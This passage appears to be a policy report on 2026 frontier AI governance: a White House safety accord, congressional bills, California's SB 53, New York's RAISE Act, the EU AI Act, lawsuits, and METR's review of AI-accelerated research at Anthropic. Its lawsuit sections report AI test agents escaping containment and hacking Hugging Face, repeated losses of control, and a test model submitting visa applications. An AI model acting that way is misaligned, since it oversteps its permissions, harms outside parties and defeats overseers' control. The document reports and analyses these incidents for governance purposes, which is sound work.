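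The letter goes further, describing the government as gaining power to deny or restrict public access to models. The order itself gives no such power, but the government had other powers. In 2026 it used an export-control directive to temporarily suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the June order as a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. His concern was reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that spring.

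### The accord of 29 September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call for a slower pace, the White House made a broader agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The six companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not limit the accord to machines smarter than people. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

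The companies agreed to establish four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord gave no dates for them. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force added some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What each company should set up | Deadline added in December |
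|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop models hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Oversight staff | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
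| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board review | An independent committee of directors that hears from the staff and auditors and makes sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Parts of the accord improve on earlier pledges. Its controls apply during training, so they should cover models that a company never sells. It also addresses governance, where SaferAI had found the widest gap between the typical safety policy and the best existing practice. Six large companies have now promised to have risk teams, audits and board committees.

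The accord is much vaguer about what the checks are for. It sets no capability threshold and no condition for pausing, and it requires companies only to "remediate" the problems they identify. A developer could set up all four layers, find that a model is dangerous, decide that a modest fix is enough, and release it. The signers also had not fully defined the "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Semafor.

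The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they will audit against. That might let them help improve the standards, but a company could also treat hiring them as the achievement, because, as Stan notes, no deadline requires the auditors to finish any work.

None of the four layers includes publication. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors, who may keep the findings private. Under the accord, outsiders will probably learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. The 2023 pledges, by contrast, included a promise of public reporting. The directors' independence also depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

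### What "morally binding" amounts to

The government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also quotes the description "It's almost like a constitution." But nobody can go to court over a breach of the accord itself, as citizens can over a breach of the Constitution.

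Assessments from the Cato Institute and Brookings, a centrist think tank, differ more about self-regulation than about the accord itself. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) appeared on the Brookings website shortly before the signing, so it is not a judgement on the accord. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for ensuring that AI developers decide in the public interest, which he thinks self-regulation alone can't do.

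A moral obligation can still affect a company's behaviour, because breaching it can cause public embarrassment. That embarrassment deters a company only if breaches are likely to become public. The accord has no provision on publication, which weakens the only penalty it has.

The president also has more forceful ways to make companies keep their promises. In October he named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late or correcting them poorly, and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the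 warning followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

A company can't know in advance what "not tolerated" means when no rule defines the offence or the punishment. The threat may well be effective, since the government can take away contracts, restrict exports or open an investigation. One of the task force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety checks might count as deception. Another vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is responsible for building the system for companies to report incidents. He has already tried to exclude Anthropic from government work, which gives the company some reason to report as little as possible to him. A statute with fixed duties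 and penalties would reduce that problem.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. The six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, when Congress had already spent months on its bills. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI "obsolete". A detailed statute could go out of date in the same way, and amending it would take longer than amending a company's policy.

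The voluntary rules were signed quickly, but their first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in the meantime. Congress can also require an audit by statute and leave the technical details to an agency, which can update the standards.

Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine the companies' models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. "They're very complex." The companies do know their models best, and the government has few people who can test them. Yet the June order gave the NSA the job of judging which models were dangerous, which would make no sense if the government couldn't learn to do it. Limited expertise is a good reason to let companies and outside specialists design the tests, but a weaker reason to let the companies decide whether they have passed.

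China was probably Trump's main consideration, judging by what he said when he cancelled the May signing. A binding rule slows only the developers that have to obey it. If testing delayed American companies by three months and Chinese companies not at all, the United States could lose part of its lead, and with it some influence over how the technology develops. How much this matters depends on the rule. A compulsory three-month wait would use up much of a short lead, but an audit carried out during development might not reduce the lead at all.

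The administration and its partners weren't consistent about whether safeguards slow development. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the White House in September that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." If that is true of the four layers, requiring them by law would not slow anyone down, and competition with China is no reason to keep them voluntary. Otherwise, the companies that carry out the accord properly will lose ground to those that don't, which is when voluntary safeguards are most likely to fail.

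### The case against

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" can reduce the risks, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. That goes too far, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any such law. But Pascal is right that the harm falls on the public, and a voluntary agreement lets the companies decide how much weight to give it.

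Liability is the obvious alternative to detailed regulation, because courts can punish a company for harm without anyone having to specify the right tests beforehand. This partly addresses the concern about speed and expertise. OpenAI already faces lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in. The March framework would keep general state laws against fraud and other harms, but it would stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. That would remove some of the pressure on developers to prevent misuse, which is the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

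Companies can also decline to sign the accord, or sign it and later leave. The signers' conduct gives some cause for concern, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Several of them also wanted government involvement. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in response to the June order that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", and Anthropic has asked for required testing. A rule that binds every firm in the market would be one way to solve the collective action problem, and only a government can impose one.

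### Where the federal bills stand

The main bills in Congress would make audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, meant to collect comments before a bill was introduced. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it takes up the part of the draft on frontier developers.

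| Proposal | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | No new testing or audit duties | Bars states from regulating AI development |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Audits twice a year | Freezes state AI development laws for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules |

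The June draft proposed a trade in which states would give up their power over AI development for three years and the largest developers would accept federal audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is a long time in this industry, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The merit of the trade depends on the audits, because pre-emption with weak federal duties could leave developers with fewer obligations than they had under state law.

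The FRONTIER Act started with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained and pressed for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A separate Obernolte bill would write the government's AI standards centre into law, and a House committee approved it in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

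The main obstacle for AI bills came after committee. By 17 September, none of the 11 that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The day before, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer had led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately. Two weeks later, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Johnson called consensus "elusive". Apparently, neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

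The accord could help or hurt the FRONTIER Act. Its text acknowledges that Congress may eventually turn the four layers into law, and companies that have already hired auditors would have less reason to fight a bill that requires audits. But House leaders who don't want a vote can now argue that the largest developers have already agreed to audits.

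## Laws in California, New York and the European Union that make company promises binding

While Congress was considering its bills, California, New York and the European Union passed laws that turn parts of the companies' safety policies into legal duties. The two state laws mostly hold a company to whatever policy it writes for itself. The European law also sets a standard that the company does not control, and carries much larger fines.

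### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have barred developers from using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

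SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, forbids no model. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm O'Melveny explains that the duty to publish a safety policy applies only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must:

- publish a safety policy, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
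- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

They must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who report dangers, who may be the only people able to see that a company has ignored its own policy. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

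The law concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The definition of a reportable incident is also so narrow that it might not cover the industry's best-known loss of control, the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in that sense.

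The first public dispute about SB 53 came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI, which had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks, replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act alone for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

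Since 2026, SB 53 has made that dispute a question of whether OpenAI broke the law, not only whether it kept its word. But a court would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote itself, and the company can benefit if the wording is ambiguous.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

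Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how they replaced much of the act's text with California's. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and adopted California's definition of the models covered. Large developers must publish safety policies and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and reports that the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027, so the law has no force yet.

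New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours. More importantly, its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have broad power to write and enforce rules. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power to add duties. If companies respond to the law with vague policies, the New York department may be able to require clearer ones without a new statute.

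### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. All such companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

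Unlike California's law, which requires a company to do what its own policy promises, the EU law requires it to reduce systemic risk whatever that policy says. The European Commission can disagree with the company about whether it has done enough. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

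A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety policy with risk tiers, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level. They send the policy and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. The EU's system therefore gives a regulator more information than California's does, but may give the public less.

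Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the European Union's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signers. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show by some other means that it does.

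Mistral's signature is surprising because the company never published the safety policy it promised in Seoul. Outsiders can't confirm whether it has written one for the AI Office, but if it has, the code has achieved something the Seoul pledge did not.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

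| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same | Over 10^25 operations, with no minimum revenue |
| Who writes the safety policy | The company | The company, subject to any rules the state adds | The company, following the code if it has signed |
| What the public sees | The policy, changes to it, and a report on each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data, and some summaries of safety documents |
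| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market, so it probably does not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53 is weaker overall but broader on this point, because it covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

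### When a company copies a careless rival

Suppose a company's policy promises filters that block dangerous questions about biology. A rival releases an equally capable model without such filters and starts winning customers. The company now wants to remove its filters, and it can do so in four ways.

| What the company does | California now, New York from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the filters and leaves its policy unchanged | Forbidden | Forbidden if the remaining systemic risk is too high |
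| Rewrites the policy, then removes them | Allowed, with disclosure | Same test, and a signer of the code must tell the AI Office |
| Uses a competitor clause already in its policy | Allowed if it meets the clause's own conditions | Same test |
| Decides that a vague standard no longer requires them | Largely silent | Same test |

In the second case, the company must publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can lawfully justify the change by saying that a rival did the same, as long as that is true. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it published both the new text and its reasons, which would easily satisfy the rule. The rule would have made more difference to xAI, which removed several commitments in 2025 without explaining why.

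In the third case, the conditions in OpenAI's competitor clause, such as staying more protective than the rival, were once only promises. California now requires large developers to follow their published policies, so the attorney general could sue if OpenAI used the clause without meeting those conditions. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is now enforceable in the same way, until Anthropic changes it.

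The fourth case is the hardest for state regulators. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard, for example, could permit weaker filters without a change in wording. The report on a new model should describe the new risk assessment, so an attentive reader might notice the difference, but if the company only changes the filters on an existing model, there may be no report for outsiders to read.

The European test stays the same in all four cases because the Act contains no competitor clause. A company might still argue that its model adds little to the danger its rival has already created. The Commission would then have to decide whether European law accepts that argument. It could reply that two unfiltered models on the market are two violations, but only because it has power over both companies and can act against the careless rival instead of excusing the company that copied it.

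### How much the fines matter

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. Suppose that company could make an extra $125 million by skipping a safeguard and launching a month early. The California fine would cancel less than 1 per cent of that gain, even if the company was certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would be $900 million, which would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above about 14 per cent.

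Both figures are simplified, since California might find several violations in one episode and the Commission may well fine a first offender much less than the maximum. But the gap is so large that the state laws must work mostly through something other than fines. The most likely mechanism is publicity, since a finding that a company broke a safety law is more embarrassing than an accusation that it broke a promise. Such a finding could also help people who sue the company for damages.

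### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

Courts can also make safeguards binding, regardless of what a company has written in its policy. Three lawsuits in San Francisco are testing this.

On 29 September 2026, the public interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI. Lotz (2026) called the case a landmark in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group argues that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

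Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) points to a California law, in effect since January, that bars a developer from defending itself on the ground that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents, rather than the company, did the hacking, but the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI knew that the agents could hack, since it was testing that ability, but it says nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

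The state's own case is stronger, mainly because the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has wider powers. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and, according to the California Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), served a subpoena at the end of September. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had described constant monitoring and secure test environments. But according to the complaint, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted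 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. This claim doesn't require a broken promise, so if it succeeds, a developer that never said anything about safety could still be liable for reckless testing.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told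 the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, had published detailed reports on the incident, and was being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found.

SB 53 overlaps with the case, although the complaint's title page cites two older laws instead. SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published policy, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its internal policies. A proven breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of almost any other law as an unfair practice. Bonta has a practical reason to rely on the older laws, because he can seek only a fine under SB 53, while the older laws let a judge change how OpenAI works.

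On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a third suit under the same Unfair Competition Law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) goes much further than the first two suits, arguing that the five have no realistic plan to control their models and "must be stopped". Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose computers were not attacked.

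Their complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. This is a problem for relying on liability, because damages can't fully deter a disaster that costs more than the company responsible could pay.

### What a ruling could change

In the original two-firm game, a firm that cuts safeguards alone earns 4, and one that keeps them earns 3. If a court always took away the extra profit, both choices would earn 3 and the firm would have no reason to cut. But if courts caught only half of the firms that cut, cutting would still earn 3.5 on average. Having to give up the extra profit therefore deters a company only if it also faces a further loss, such as a penalty, legal costs or an order that slows its work.

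A court order may matter most to OpenAI, because a judge could require continuous monitoring of every test, or a delay after each escape, and OpenAI could not remove those requirements by changing its own policy.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. An order against one developer would raise its costs and leave its rivals free to test as before, at least for a while. But if a court ruled that reckless testing is a public nuisance, other developers would have to assume they could be sued next, including Anthropic and Meta, which have reported escapes of their own.

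Liability for misleading statements may also discourage companies from making firm promises. A company that promises constant monitoring and fails to provide it can be sued for deception, while one that promised little is safer. SB 53 creates a similar incentive by penalising companies for breaking their own policies. Lawyers could respond by replacing "we will" with "we may", and SaferAI's comparison of policies suggests that much of the industry already writes that way. SB 53 limits this by listing topics that a policy must address, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. The nuisance claim avoids the problem because it depends on what a company did rather than what it promised.

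### Which companies wanted these laws

The developers have not lobbied as a group. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Critics answered that California would have no way to verify or enforce compliance, and that a company could follow the European code in Europe while offering Californians a less safe product.

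OpenAI's position changed after the break-in. Forkast reports that the company endorsed several California AI bills, including AB 1864, which covers AI and biological threats. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which state rules become the national standard in practice. A company facing a state investigation has obvious reasons to support state legislation, but after pausing training twice on its own, OpenAI also had good reason to want laws that would bind its competitors.

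Leading the Future, a political group that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped to fund, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers a patchwork of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In Europe, Mistral's chief executive and dozens of other business leaders asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, shortly before Mistral signed the Act's code of practice.

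Anthropic could support SB 53 without changing much, because it already published a policy, reports on its models and a log of changes. A law that makes rivals do the same removes any advantage they had from doing less. Supporting it served Anthropic's own interest, in the way the two-firm game predicts for a firm that would rather keep its safeguards if others had to keep theirs.

A company can also fight a transparency law in court. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, a different California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, though OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to publish information against its will. Sokhansanj observes that the same arguments could be used against other transparency laws. SB 53 is probably easier to defend because it lets companies redact trade secrets, but a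 ruling for xAI would encourage a challenge to SB 53. Congress could also override both state laws.

### Small firms and ageing rules

California does not require a safety policy from a start-up with $20 million in revenue, even if it has trained a frontier model. New York's lawmakers moved in the same direction when they replaced their original test, which was based on the cost of training, with California's definition. Critics' frequent objection that complying with AI regulation is cheap for a large company and ruinous for a small one therefore applies poorly to the state laws.

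SB 53's revenue exemption also creates a problem, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a very powerful model but sells nothing would be exempt from most of the law. The European law has no such exemption for models with systemic risk, so it covers that laboratory once the laboratory offers the model in Europe, but it also places a heavier burden on smaller companies.

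The complaint that rules quickly become outdated is stronger, at least for the computing thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet V3 competed with some of the best models at the time. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss more models that are capable enough to be dangerous.

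All three laws allow some correction. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though the legislature has to adopt them. New York's financial regulator can write new rules. The European Commission can change its threshold, and can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk because of what it can do.

Companies can update their safety policies whenever they learn something, so the policies go out of date more slowly than a list of required tests would. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was partly about this. But SB 53 lets a company drop a good test to save money as freely as it lets the company adopt a better one. A company can currently weaken a safeguard and wait up to 30 days to explain why. California could instead require notice before a company weakens a safeguard, while letting it strengthen one immediately.

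## Whether outside evaluators and regulators can keep pace

A rule triggered by a model's capability works only if someone can measure that capability in time. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR, which had spent eleven weeks at the company, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. If so, the public found out almost 17 weeks late, and Anthropic released two versions of Fable in the meantime. Anthropic had let METR see far more than the law required, so the delay may well be longer at companies that share less.

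### How Anthropic defines the threshold

In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The November statement concerns the second condition.

For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

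Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithms must improve at three times their usual speed to double the overall rate.

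Anthropic narrowed the definition in July. Under the new definition, the company has not crossed the threshold if overall progress holds steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that whatever is offsetting AI's help might continue to offset it. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing improvement, but it also means a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

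### What crossing it sets off

Under the policy in force until February 2026, Anthropic would have had to hold back a model that dramatically accelerated AI research until it had at least ASL-4 security, unless it used the exception that applied when rivals were careless.

Under the current policy, crossing the threshold triggers the commitments to delay that depend on rivals. It also triggers a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information.

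Even the review may not be due yet, because Anthropic must get one only for models that cross the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic concludes that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic can therefore consistently say that it has crossed the threshold as a company but that no model it sells has. The commitments about rivals also cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so they could apply sooner.

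Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to update that sentence before it sold shares. The legal pressure on its safety reports is much weaker because California's fines are small.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR took no payment for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out five days before the filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

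Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the company could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's records being complete.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence for that figure varies considerably by method.

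| Method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using evidence the public cannot see | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR offers two explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

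An evaluator who tested only released models would have missed some of the best evidence that AI progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that interpretation hard to sustain.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose only that there were redactions and which findings relied on the redacted material. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic executive responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work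 harder to check.

Anthropic has a plausible reason to hide the evidence from competitors, but that reason doesn't justify hiding it from a regulator that can keep secrets. The European Commission can already demand such information about models on the European market. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

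*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

nostalgebraist (2024) offers a competing explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread that now covers METR's report. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace on the public version of the index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

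This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR partly agrees with it about late 2025. The two accounts differ mainly on what is sustaining the pace now, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. A second acceleration at Anthropic would be hard to attribute to a late start on reasoning models, so the question may become clearer in 2027, but a regulator would want an answer before then.

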